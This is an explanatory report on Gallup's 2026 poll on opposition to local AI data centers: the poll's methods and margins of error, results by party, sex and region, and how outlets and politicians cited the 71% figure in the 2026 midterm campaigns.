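# Gallup's 2026 finding on opposition to AI data centers and its part in the US midterm campaigns

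## Data centers, the 2026 midterms and how to read a poll

In May 2026 the pollster Gallup reported that 71% of American adults opposed building an AI data center in their area. An AI data center is a large building full of computers that train or run artificial intelligence systems, and it uses a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Gallup first asked about data centers that March, eight months before the midterm elections. Its article on the result, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, ended with the forecast that data centers could become an important campaign issue and that politicians who favored one in their own area were probably taking a risk. In November the Democrats, many of whom had promised to restrict data centers, won by a wide margin.

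Gallup asked people about a data center near their homes. In November they voted for members of Congress and governors, but local officials make much of the decision about where data centers go. Someone can oppose a data center down the road without considering it when they vote. Whether Gallup's figure is evidence about those votes depends on what people disliked about data centers, what else was on their minds in 2026, and what a poll question can measure.

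### Why people object to data centers, and why some want them

Ordinary data centers store files and run online services. AI data centers use far more powerful chips, and Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, says they need vastly more electricity and land. The biggest cover hundreds of acres and draw as much power as a midsize city. Data centers of all kinds use 26% of the electricity in Virginia, which has the world's highest concentration of them, compared with 4% nationally. Jacobson (2026), in *Data centers need a lot of energy*, collected projections that the national share will grow to between 9% and 25%, for various years between 2028 and 2050.

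Electricity bills are the most immediate complaint. A large data center needs new power plants, transmission lines and grid connections, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers instead of charging the developer alone. In June 2025 Monitoring Analytics, the independent watchdog for the Mid-Atlantic grid operator PJM, attributed 70% of the region's price increase over the previous year, or $9.3 billion, to demand from data centers. Tran converts this into $300 to $400 a year for each household. That is probably too high, since it assigns the whole sum to households although businesses buy power from the same grid. Some analysts also partly blame the increase on PJM's unreliable forecasts of supply and demand. Even a third of Tran's figure would be about $10 a month.

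Water is a more local problem. Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. The industry uses much less water than farming does, but a single site can strain a supply that is already short. In Newton County, Georgia, people living near a $750 million Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began.

Developers also need huge tracts of land, so they have gone deeper into the countryside. Levy (2026) reports in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* that this has united conservative ranchers and left-leaning environmental groups against them. Neighbors complain of noise, and of exhaust from the gas turbines that some sites run for power. Many also resent the terms of the deals. Texas alone gives data centers a tax break worth more than a billion dollars a year, and companies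 often have local officials sign nondisclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, residents learned of a planned Microsoft data center only after city, county and utility officials had discussed it for over a year.

Supporters talk mostly about jobs and taxes. Construction employs many electricians, plumbers and welders, and the building trades unions send members to town meetings to argue for projects. In Quincy, Washington, data centers make up more than half of the local property-tax base, according to the investor Gavin Baker in Axios' *Let data reign* (2026). Baker also argues that newer cooling systems, which recirculate their water, can cut freshwater use sharply. The case for jobs is weaker after construction, because a finished data center needs few people to run it, and a town that also forgives most of the taxes may gain little.

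### What was at stake on November 3

Voters were choosing all 435 members of the House of Representatives, 35 of the 100 senators and 36 governors. The governorships mattered at least as much as Congress for data centers, because states grant many of the tax exemptions and regulate the utilities. By August several governors had suspended their states' exemptions for new projects, and Kathy Hochul of New York, a Democrat, had ordered a one-year ban on large data centers.

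The Democrats took both houses of Congress. By December 4 they had 260 House seats, with two races still uncalled. A majority of that size was last elected in 1990, according to Lee's *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). In the Senate they gained nine seats, their biggest midterm gain since 1958, for a majority of 56 to 44, according to Associated Press' *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They also took six governorships from the Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada, Iowa and, when the last votes came in, Alaska.

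The Democrats' victory was so broad that it is hard to credit any single issue. The president's party usually loses seats at midterms and had gained House seats in only two since the Second World War. Bickerton (2026), in *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*, names the cost of living and the war in Iran among the reasons voters turned against President Donald Trump. Democrats who campaigned against data centers and won might therefore have won without raising the issue.

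### The politics before the vote

Data centers had been an issue in elections before Gallup asked about them. Tran writes that in 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, threw out their entire town council after the approval of an Amazon data center. Those voters could act on their grievance directly because the council had control over what had angered them.

The contests of November 2025 were larger, but the part data centers played in them is less clear. Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" toward the grid, and Mikie Sherrill, whose policies included a similar proposal, won in New Jersey. In Georgia, two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, unseated Republicans on the Public Service Commission, which sets utility rates, by more than 25 points. Hubbard had complained of "sweetheart deals" for big technology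 companies while residents paid much higher rates. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, took the three results as a sign that the issue had resonated, but added that no exit polls yet showed whether people had voted with data centers in mind. Georgia is the best evidence of the three because the commissioners deal with little besides electricity prices, though even there, voters angry about their bills may not have blamed data centers.

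The White House tried to deal with electricity bills first. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Under the terms in the Federal Register's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), the companies will "build, bring, or buy" the generating capacity they need and pay for the power lines that serve them. They will also negotiate separate rates with utilities and pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge is voluntary, and Trump's proclamation contains no penalty for a company that breaks it. In July he extended it to more than 200 further signers, including governors, developers and power providers, according to w.media's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge to include 200 more utilities and DC developers* (2026). The companies signed on the third day of Gallup's interviews, which ran from March 2 to March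 18.

Three weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed to stop construction altogether. Their bill, the US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would impose a moratorium, a temporary legal halt, on building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. It applies to any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and also to any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring, among other things:

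- federal approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent job losses and share the industry's wealth
- a local right to reject a data center, with no government subsidy and no increase in consumers' electricity bills

Much of this has more to do with AI than with buildings. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were trying to restrain AI by blocking construction, which a government can stop more easily than it can regulate AI. Their moratorium bill had little chance of passing, as Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) noted on the day they announced it. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors.

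Maine came closer in April, when its legislature passed LD 307, a bill to ban data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. It would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on April 24. She explained in *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307* (Office of Governor Janet Mills) that she supported a moratorium and would have signed one that exempted a single project, a $550 million data center on the site of a closed paper mill in the town of Jay. The mill had supplied an estimated 22% of Jay's tax base. Mills expected the data center to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones, and local officials had written to her in support. Five days after the veto, the House voted 72 to 65 to override it, well short of the two-thirds needed, as Budion (2026) reported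 in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. A national percentage can hide local differences, since a town that has lost its main employer may see a data center quite differently from a suburb worried about noise.

Trump defended data centers more openly than almost any candidate in a close race. He considers them essential to winning an AI race against China. In August he said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one because the jobs and taxes were "enormous", though he conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help." *Trump keeps embracing data centers even as they become toxic* (Bedayn, Levy and Bauer, 2026) reports that by then the Senate Republicans' campaign committee had warned that the party could lose a seat because of anger over data centers.

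On August 31 Trump went further. He wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor", and that those that wanted to be rich should "let Data Reign." He added, "If we kill the Golden Goose, you will only have yourselves to blame." The post frustrated some of his supporters, Axios reported, and it gave Democrats a quotation to use against Republicans who had spent weeks distancing themselves from the subject. In October he shifted toward the position that worried Republican candidates had been urging him to take. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot* covered the change.

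Investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were also spending money to elect candidates friendly to AI, largely through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Dark money groups are political nonprofits that do not have to disclose their donors, so voters who see their ads may have no way to learn who paid for them.

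### How to read a poll about data centers

**Margin of error.** A poll's sample will differ a little from the population by chance, and the margin of error is the usual measure of that difference. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the margin at the customary 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 61% of the 1,320 adult citizens surveyed in the summer of 2026 opposed new data centers in their area. The formula gives a margin of 2.6 points, so the true share probably lay between about 58% and 64%. Real margins are somewhat wider because pollsters adjust their samples to match the population. The margin also leaves out errors that aren't due to chance, such as those from a slanted question, which can be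 much larger.

A poll question about data centers in general does not measure opposition to one nearby, or vice versa. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents did not think it good to build data centers at a rapid rate, while only 14% were willing to live close to one. At least 22% therefore did not object to rapid construction but did not say they would live near a data center. Gallup's question, which mentioned AI, asked about the respondent's own area, so the 71% includes some people who would accept data centers elsewhere, but the figure does not show how many.

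Pollsters let people answer "strongly" or "somewhat" to distinguish data center opponents who will spend evenings at zoning hearings from those who will soon forget the subject. In Gallup's survey, 48% of adults were strongly opposed, about two-thirds of all opponents. Strong opponents can block a local project through protests and lawsuits, without an election.

**Salience** is how much an issue matters to a voter compared with other issues. People can feel strongly about an issue without voting on it. A farmer may detest the data center planned next to her land and still choose her senator based on the war in Iran. After the election, the Associated Press judged that data centers had not been among the top issues for most voters, in a report ABC News published as *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Yet campaigns had spent more than $380 million on television advertisements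 that mentioned them. The spending is evidence of what campaign managers believed would work, which may differ from what voters cared about. To learn what voters cared about, a pollster has to ask them which issues decided their vote, as exit polls do, but even their answers can mislead when the issue is data centers. Many candidates presented data centers as a cause of high electricity prices, so a voter who named the cost of living may or may not have had them in mind.

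## What Gallup asked and what it found

Gallup asked about data centers in its annual March telephone survey on the environment. Interviewers asked people whether they would "strongly favor, somewhat favor, somewhat oppose, or strongly oppose" having a data center built "in your area to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." The wording comes from the topline, the sheet of exact questions, results and methods that Gallup (2026) published with its article.

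Seven percent of adults were strongly in favor, 20% somewhat in favor, 23% somewhat opposed and 48% strongly opposed, while 3% had no opinion. The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. In total, 71% were opposed and 27% were in favor.

Respondents had to decide for themselves what "your area" meant, which could be the end of the street or the far side of the county. Interviewers did not say how big the building would be, what jobs and taxes it might bring, or who would pay for its power lines. They also offered no neutral answer. Some of the 43% who chose one of the two "somewhat" answers would probably have taken one, so the figure for strong opposition is more dependable than the figure for total opposition. Even if everyone who was somewhat opposed had switched to neutral, opponents would still have outnumbered supporters by 48% to 27%.

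The mention of AI may also have affected the answers. It gave people who distrust the technology another reason to object, and people who want the United States to lead in it a reason to agree. Gallup asked only one version of the question, so nobody can tell which effect was larger.

### The sample and its margin of error

Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by phone between March 2 and March 18, covering all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Interviewers dialed random landline and cell phone numbers, conducted at least 80% of the interviews on cell phones, and spoke Spanish with people who mainly used it. When they reached a landline, they asked for the household member with the next birthday so that the survey wouldn't include too many of the people who usually answer the phone.

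Some groups answer pollsters' calls more readily than others, so Gallup weighted the results, counting people from underrepresented groups more heavily. It matched the sample to the country on sex, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education, region, population density, type of phone service and party identification. Party is the hardest to match because no census counts it, so Gallup used the average of its three most recent polls. Even if the sample had contained five points too many Democrats and five too few Republicans, the 12-point difference between the parties would have raised the national opposition figure by only 0.6 points.

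Gallup gives a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, so the true level of opposition was probably between 67% and 75%. For strong opposition the range is 44% to 52%, so it is unclear whether strong opponents were a majority of adults. For a result of 71% in a simple random sample of 1,000 people, the margin would be only 2.8 points. Gallup's margin also allows for weighting, and pollsters normally quote the margin for an even split, where it is largest.

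Gallup found 71% opposed, a majority too large to be plausibly explained by sampling error, but other pollsters found less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 49% opposed in a survey that ended the same month as Gallup's. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% opposed, using wording very close to Gallup's.

### Party, sex and region

Every large group that Gallup broke out had a majority against a local data center. The groups differed more in how strongly they felt.

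| Group | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Total opposed | Total in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 48% | 23% | 71% | 27% |
| Democrats | 56% | 19% | 75% | 23% |
| Independents | 48% | 26% | 74% | 24% |
| Republicans | 39% | 24% | 63% | 34% |
| Women | 55% | 21% | 76% | 20% |
| Men | 43% | 25% | 68% | 31% |

The 4-point margin of error applies only to the whole sample. Smaller groups have larger margins, in inverse proportion to the square root of their size. AP-NORC's *April 2026 Topline* (2026), from an unrelated poll, lists a margin of 2.6 points for all 2,596 adults but 6 points for the 516 who were independents or gave no party.

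Gallup did not publish the number of people it interviewed from each party. If there were 330 in each, the margin of error for one party would be 4 × √(1,000/330), or about 7 points. Both figures in a comparison can be off, so the margin for the gap between two parties would be √(7² + 7²), or about 10 points. The one-point gap between Democrats and independents is well within that margin, so independents could easily have been the more opposed of the two.

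The 12-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is just outside that margin, so it is probably real, but the true gap could have been as small as 2 points or as large as 22. The evidence is better for a difference in strong opposition, where the parties were 17 points apart. A clear majority of Republicans still opposed having a data center nearby, between 56% and 70% given a 7-point margin of error. A Republican candidate who welcomed one could not count on the party's own supporters to agree.

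Women and men each made up about half the sample, so the margin of error for the gap between them is about 8 points. That makes their 8-point difference in total opposition borderline, while their 12-point difference in strong opposition is more convincing. Gallup found no meaningful differences in total opposition by age, race, education, income or how urban an area was. Across the age, race, education and income groups in the topline, total opposition ranged only from 67%, in households earning $100,000 or more, to 74%, among adults under 35 and middle-income households.

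Gallup found that opposition was 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West. With about 250 respondents in each region, the margin of error for the difference between two regions would be roughly 11 points. The 13-point gap between the Midwest and the West barely exceeds that margin, and because it is the largest of the six possible gaps, it is also the most likely to be partly due to chance.

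The regional figures are of little use for judging any one state's election. A national sample of 1,000 would typically include about 90 people from Texas, 35 from Ohio and fewer than 20 from Wisconsin. Gallup published no state results, and samples that small could not have produced reliable ones.

Opinion differed more by concern for the environment than by party. Among adults who worried about the quality of the environment, 78% opposed a local data center, compared with 52% of those who did not worry. Since 71% of all adults were opposed, the unworried group must have been roughly a quarter of the sample. The margin of error for that group would then be about 8 points, so the 52% may not have been a true majority.

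Worry about the availability and cost of energy made much less difference. Opposition was 73% among people who were worried and 65% among people who were not. One would expect a wider gap if fear of higher bills were the main cause of opposition.

### The comparison with nuclear power plants

Gallup modeled its question on an older one about building a nuclear power plant in the respondent's area "as one of the ways to provide electricity for the U.S." In March 2026, 53% opposed a nuclear plant and 45% favored one. Opposition to a data center was 18 points higher among the same 1,000 people.

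Interviewers rotated the two questions, so some people were asked about the nuclear plant first and others about the data center. Thinking about a nuclear plant first might make a data center seem mild by comparison, or people who had just opposed one large project might oppose the next out of habit. Rotation spreads such effects over both questions, which makes the comparison fairer, but it does not remove them from the 71%, since about half the respondents presumably answered the nuclear question first.

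The highest opposition to a local nuclear plant that Gallup has recorded was 63%, in 2001 and 2005. Opposition to a local data center was 8 points higher, more than sampling error would normally explain. But strong opposition to nuclear plants peaked at 44%, which is too close to the 48% for data centers to count as a clear difference. Gallup has asked the nuclear question only six times, in 2001, in each year from 2004 to 2007, and in 2026. It has no reading from the years just after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, when opposition may well have been higher than 63%.

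The 18-point difference between opposition to data centers and opposition to nuclear plants comes much more from men than from women. In Gallup's topline results, 68% of men opposed a data center and 38% opposed a nuclear plant, a difference of 30 points. Among women, the figures were 76% and 67%, a difference of 9 points. The difference was also larger among adults under 35 (27 points) than among those 55 and older (10 points). Data centers were so much less popular than nuclear plants partly because men and younger adults had become fairly comfortable with nuclear power.

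People's views on a local nuclear plant also depended heavily on their views of nuclear energy. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 71% of people who wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear energy favored a plant in their area, while 86% of those who wanted less emphasis opposed one. Gallup published no similar breakdown of data center views by opinion of AI. The two questions also described different benefits. A nuclear plant supplies electricity, which everyone uses, whereas Gallup described the data center as supporting AI, which some people would rather do without.

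Fortune (2026) reported that people would rather live near a nuclear power plant than a data center, but Gallup did not ask respondents to choose between the two. The percentages imply that at least 18% of adults opposed a data center without opposing a nuclear plant. Some others may have opposed only the nuclear plant.

### The earlier question about worry

Before asking its two questions about construction, Gallup asked respondents how much they personally worried about each of eight environmental problems, which interviewers read out in random order. One was "the environmental impact of artificial intelligence, or AI, data centers." Forty-six percent worried about it a great deal, 24% a fair amount, 16% only a little and 13% not at all.

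Data centers ranked fourth on the list. Gallup reported in its article on the environmental questions that more people worried a great deal about polluted drinking water (56%) and the supply of fresh water (53%). Pollution of rivers and lakes came third, at 50%. Data centers were 2 points ahead of global warming, which had 44% in the list that UPI (2026) published, but that difference is too small to show which worried people more.

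The worry question could have increased opposition later in the interview. It presented data centers as an environmental problem, in a survey largely about such problems, so a person who had never thought about them learned that there was something to worry about. Someone who has told an interviewer that data centers worry them a great deal may also be reluctant to welcome one a few minutes later, because people like to be consistent. Rotating the two construction questions could not correct for this, because the worry question came before both.

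There are also reasons to think the effect was small. The worry question was number 14 and the construction questions were numbers 50 and 51, so respondents probably thought about many other things in between. According to the energy topline that Gallup (2026) released from the same survey, the question immediately before the construction questions was about whether the country should put more emphasis on solar, wind, nuclear power, natural gas, oil and coal. Many respondents would also have known about the disputes over data centers from the news.

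The published data cannot show whether the order of the questions affected the answers. To measure that effect, Gallup would have had to ask half the sample the worry question first and the other half the construction question first, then compare the two halves. Even then, with 500 people in each, Gallup could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 8 points.

Gallup noted that levels of worry about data centers' environmental impact largely matched levels of opposition. 70% worried at least a fair amount and 71% were opposed to having one nearby, though these were not necessarily the same people. Among Democrats, 56% worried a great deal and 56% were strongly opposed. Among Republicans, 27% worried a great deal but 39% were strongly opposed, so at least 12% of Republicans were strongly opposed without being greatly worried about the environment.

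### The reasons people gave

In April Gallup ran a web survey asking people why they favored or opposed a data center in their area. *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the sample was 2,054 adults from the Gallup Panel, a standing group of people who take the company's surveys. They were not the people Gallup had telephoned in March. People answered in their own words, and Gallup sorted the answers into categories. Some answers fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

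Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers consume, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes* lists quality of life next, at 22%, a category that included traffic, property values, health and the space data centers take up. About a fifth brought up economic harm, such as higher utility bills or the cost to taxpayers, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise.

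Objections to AI itself were less common. Fourteen percent of opponents disliked or distrusted AI, and 12% worried that it would replace human workers. Roughly three-quarters or more of opponents gave neither reason, so opposition to a local data center is weak evidence that a person wants the government to restrict AI.

These percentages are of opponents, not of all adults. If opposition was the same in April as in March, the 18% who named water would be about 13% of all adults, and the half who mentioned resources of any kind would be about 36%.

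Two-thirds of supporters cited economic benefits, including 55% who mentioned jobs and 13% who mentioned tax revenue. Only 27% of adults were in favor, so the supporters who mentioned jobs were about 15% of the public. Few supporters repeated the technology industry's broader case. 6% wrote that AI was the future or inevitable, and 9% wrote that they already used it.

Open-ended answers show what comes to mind first. A person who wrote about water might also have disliked the noise, and would probably have said so if Gallup had asked about it. For the same reason, the survey may understate concern about electricity bills, and some of the people who wrote about energy use may have been thinking of what it would cost them. Still, candidates talked about bills more than anything else, while people who opposed data centers in the spring were more likely to bring up water, energy and land unprompted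 than bills.

### Gallup's forecast and the questions it left out

Jeffrey Jones, who wrote the article for Gallup, based his forecast of political risk on the intensity of the opposition. He also expected proposed data centers to provoke local activism and lawsuits. He thought data centers could become an important issue in local and state elections, but he made no prediction about Congress.

The survey supports the prediction about activism better than the one about elections. With 48% of adults strongly opposed, almost every area probably has enough determined residents to fight a project. Defeating a politician requires many more people, all willing to change their vote over data centers, and an opponent who takes a different position on them. Gallup didn't measure how many people would change their vote or whether opposing candidates disagree on the issue.

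Gallup did not ask how important data centers were to people compared with other issues, or whether a candidate's position on them would affect their vote. It also did not ask about moratoriums. Someone can object to a data center nearby and still think the government should not forbid companies to build them, so the 71% does not measure support for the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced, or for Maine's bill.

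The article described most Americans as having a "not in my backyard" attitude, which normally means accepting a project as long as it is somewhere else. Gallup did not ask about data centers elsewhere, so it could not tell how many opponents would accept them there. Those opponents might vote differently on a national ban from people who wanted no more data centers anywhere.

The sample also represented all adults, many of whom do not vote in midterm elections. Total opposition varied so little by age, education and income that voters were probably opposed too, but Gallup did not report their views separately. It also did not ask whether respondents lived near an existing or proposed data center, so the results do not separate people who had been fighting a project for months from those for whom the question was hypothetical.

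Gallup does not appear to have repeated the question before the election. At the end of November 2026, its *Energy* page listed no result on data centers newer than the May article. The 71% comes from one survey, taken before the veto in Maine and more than five months before Trump told communities to "let Data Reign." Opinion may have changed considerably after the survey. Annenberg repeated its own question and found that opposition had risen 12 points by July. Gallup's next regular survey on the environment is due in March 2027.

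## How news outlets and politicians used the Gallup figure

Gallup published its article on May 13. Within days, outlets on the left and the right had repeated its main result, that about seven in ten adults opposed an AI data center in their area and nearly half were strongly opposed. Nearly all of them reported these figures correctly. They differed much more over what the result meant, and several got related details wrong.

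### The first reports

Some of the plainest reports came from right-leaning outlets. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Most Americans Oppose AI Data Centers In Their Communities, New Poll Shows* gave Gallup's percentages and the opponents' main reasons, under a headline almost the same as Gallup's. The Washington Times (2026) also included the interview dates, sample size and margin of error.

The Washington Times then reported that 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 39% of Republicans had a "not in my backyard" attitude, but those are Gallup's figures for strong opposition only. Total opposition was 75%, 74% and 63%, respectively. An attentive reader could have caught the error, because national opposition couldn't be 70% if no group was above 56%. Anyone who missed it would have concluded that most Republicans did not mind a data center nearby, when nearly two-thirds opposed one.

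Both outlets also presented people's reasons as results of the same survey, but those reasons came from a separate Gallup web survey in April. The mix-up matters little by itself because people's reasons probably didn't change much in a month, but other writers later turned it into a worse error.

Semafor, a news site, wrote that the result showed how "politically toxic" data centers had become. Gallup's own forecast of political risk was only slightly milder. Semafor added that the numbers helped explain why politicians in both parties had made data centers a "scapegoat" while energy prices rose. "Scapegoat" implies that data centers did not deserve the blame, which an opinion poll cannot establish. Gallup's results are also weak evidence that people blamed data centers for energy prices at all, because only about a fifth of opponents mentioned any economic harm.

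The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, published the most political reading of the poll in the first two days. Its article *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026) described the poll as a sign that the Trump administration's push for rapid construction might be losing public support. Gallup had asked the question only once, so the poll could not show that support had fallen. Gallup also had not asked about Trump's policy, and a Republican could want the country to build data centers quickly but still oppose one nearby.

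The other facts the Examiner cited were better evidence for its warning. Electricity prices had risen 6.1% in the year to April, nearly double the overall rate of inflation, and the research firm BloombergNEF expected data centers' demand for power to grow from about 35 gigawatts in 2024 to more than 100 by 2035. Voters notice their electricity bills even if no one plans to build a data center near them. The Examiner was also more careful about method than The Washington Times, telling readers that the reasons came from a separate survey.

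On the left, the journalist David Sirota used stronger language in *Why Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026), writing the day after Gallup's release that the poll "confirms that most Americans hate the prospect" of a data center coming to their community. The socialist magazine Jacobin also published the piece. Someone who is somewhat opposed to a data center does not necessarily hate the idea, and Gallup's figure for strong opposition, 48%, does not establish a majority. The headline of Jacobin's *Nobody Wants Data Centers in Their Backyard* (2026) also left out the 27% who were in favor.

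Sirota thought the opposition was predictable because data centers bring their neighbors obvious nuisances and few obvious benefits. The answers Gallup collected in April mostly fit that explanation. However, Sirota listed noise first among the nuisances, and only 16% of opponents mentioned pollution, the category in which Gallup included noise. Supporters' main reason for wanting a data center was jobs, so some of the disagreement was about whether the benefits would arrive.

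Bonifield, writing for the technology site The Verge, correctly described the two samples and the totals for each party, but wrote that half of the opponents had named resources such as water and electricity as their "top concern." Gallup had not asked anyone to rank their concerns, so the 50% is the share of opponents who mentioned resources at all.

### Gallup's figure and the industry's money

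Semafor used the figure again in an item about AI's growing role in the elections. The item began with a New York Times report that Andreessen Horowitz was the largest donor of the midterms so far and was supporting pro-AI candidates. Semafor contrasted the firm with politicians who were campaigning against data centers, and cited Gallup to show that the public agreed with them. The item ended with a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where groups for and against AI regulation were spending heavily on a candidate who wanted curbs on the technology.

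These facts may each be accurate, but they concern different issues, and presenting them together suggests a contest between the industry's money and 70% of the public. Pro-AI candidates wanted light or purely federal regulation of AI, and a candidate could hold that view and still oppose a local data center. Likewise, someone who told Gallup they didn't want a data center nearby might have had no opinion about regulating AI models. Fewer than one in six opponents mentioned a dislike or distrust of AI.

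The day after Gallup's release, the newsletter Tech Brew wrote that Big Tech was putting money behind "pro-data center candidates." If that description had been accurate, Gallup's figure would have directly measured how unpopular the candidates' position was. Tech Brew also wrote that half of the people surveyed opposed data centers because of their water and energy use. The correct figure was half of the opponents, or about 36% of all adults, and it covered all resources, including farmland and forests.

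In June the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress cited Gallup's 71% figure in a petition. The group reported the figure accurately and footnoted Gallup's article, although it credited "polls" in the plural. It then wrote that Americans rejected "billionaires' dangerous AI data center money grab" and asked Congress to save communities from a takeover. Resentment of billionaires was not among the main reasons for opposition that Gallup reported. People who were angry at the companies' owners may have complained about water or their bills instead, so the survey does not rule out such resentment, but it does not support attributing it to 71% of the country.

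Bernie Sanders also tied the Gallup figure to tech money in a post. As a sponsor of the national moratorium bill, he had more reason than most to cite the poll, but Gallup did not ask about the moratorium or tech money.

### Explaining the August primaries

By August, when the figure was nearly five months old, writers had begun using it to explain election results. In Michigan, one of several states that held primaries on August 4, Abdul El-Sayed narrowly won the Democratic nomination for the Senate after calling for a halt to new data centers until the federal government had set rules for them.

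NPR reported on El-Sayed's campaign in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026), a story carried by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB. NPR accurately described the Gallup poll as one from earlier in the year about people's own areas, and concluded only that candidates' attempts to exploit the backlash were unsurprising. The figure can support little more than that. If 71% of adults oppose data centers in their area, a campaign has a reason to try the issue, whether or not it wins votes. NPR noted that data centers had not been the centerpiece of El-Sayed's pitch, although the story's headline described them as "driving voters to candidates."

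Two days later, Juliana Keeping, who runs an advocacy communications firm in Washington, D.C., made a much bolder claim about the same primaries in a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026). She wrote that voters had punished politicians for ignoring obvious signs of public anger, including Gallup's poll.

Keeping's examples vary in strength. In the Kansas governor's race, the Democrat Ethan Corson lost his primary, which she attributed to his centrist position on data centers. But Kansas Republicans nominated Ty Masterson, whose position she described as similar, despite attacks on him over tax incentives for the industry. She also cited El-Sayed's victory, though he had won narrowly and mostly on other themes. William Lawrence is a better example because he won a Democratic House primary in Michigan after building his campaign around a moratorium.

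Her most convincing case was also the smallest. Residents of Festus, a Missouri city of 12,000, were fighting a planned $6 billion data center and drove neighbors to the polls. A Republican who had criticized how officials communicated about the project won a county nomination against several rivals who had said nothing on record about it. This case came closest to the situation in Gallup's question, because voters had a particular data center in mind and were choosing a candidate for local office.

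Keeping ended by calling for a national moratorium and urging Congress to support the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. The Examiner's news report in May had treated the 71% figure as a warning for a Republican president. In August, with no new Gallup poll in between, the Examiner published Keeping's argument, which used the same figure to support a democratic socialist's bill.

Later in August some opponents of data centers switched to a higher figure. In an Embold Research poll published by the news site Heatmap, 75% opposed a data center near them. Benzinga (2026) reported that Sanders cited the poll as proof that opinion had shifted toward his proposed pause. Embold had asked the question before, and the new result did show a shift. But the question was about people's own areas, so Sanders was using local opposition to argue for a national halt, as others had done with Gallup's figure.

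### Comparing the left and the right

Breitbart, a right-wing outlet close to Trump's movement, reported Gallup's results faithfully on May 19. The article ended by promoting a book on a MAGA approach to AI. The promotion was probably routine, but it gave readers a sort of remedy, which was for conservatives to have their own plan for the technology rather than refuse to build it.

Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered the same subject in August but cited Heatmap's figure of 75% opposed instead of Gallup's 71%. It emphasized how quickly opposition had risen from 42% a year earlier, and much of the article consists of political professionals marveling at the change. To explain the rise, it quoted Oil PAC Tracker, a social media account that listed secret agreements with local officials, arrests at council meetings, higher utility bills and technology executives' predictions of mass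 unemployment. Common Dreams itself responded to Trump's praise for the jobs by pointing out that finished data centers employ few people for their size.

In October, Common Dreams' opinion piece *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) described the country as largely united against AI data centers and advised Democrats to take advantage of that in November. After the vote, the headline of Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* (2026) presented both the companies and their data centers as losers.

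Breitbart and Common Dreams differed roughly as one would expect. The divide is much less clear between the Examiner's two pieces and the Common Dreams article.

| | Washington Examiner, news, May | Washington Examiner, opinion, August | Common Dreams, news, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Gallup, 71% | Gallup, 71% | Heatmap and Embold, 75% |
| Other facts chosen | Electricity prices, forecasts of power demand | Primary results, air pollution, secrecy, tax breaks | Rise from 42% in a year, few permanent jobs |
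| Who is at fault | No one directly | Technology companies and their billionaire owners | AI developers and executives |
| Remedy | None | National moratorium | None, though the October opinion piece wanted a national moratorium |

Keeping was an outside contributor, so her piece is not evidence of the Examiner's own view. Still, a conservative outlet was willing to run an attack on Silicon Valley that could have appeared on the progressive site Common Dreams with few changes.

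Gallup's question did not mention a policy, a company or a politician, so people with different aims could easily cite the result. People who want to ban data centers can use the 71% figure, and so can people who only want developers to pay for their own power lines. People in the industry can cite it as a reason to offer towns better terms, and Semafor noted that technology companies were already looking for ways to make the projects more attractive. Majorities of both parties were opposed, so writers on either side could cite the figure without having to explain away their own readers' views. Opponents also gave varied reasons, so a writer who blamed energy prices and one who blamed pollution could each find some support in them. Because the reasons varied, the figure is weak evidence for any one of these causes over the others.

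### Errors that grew as people repeated the figure

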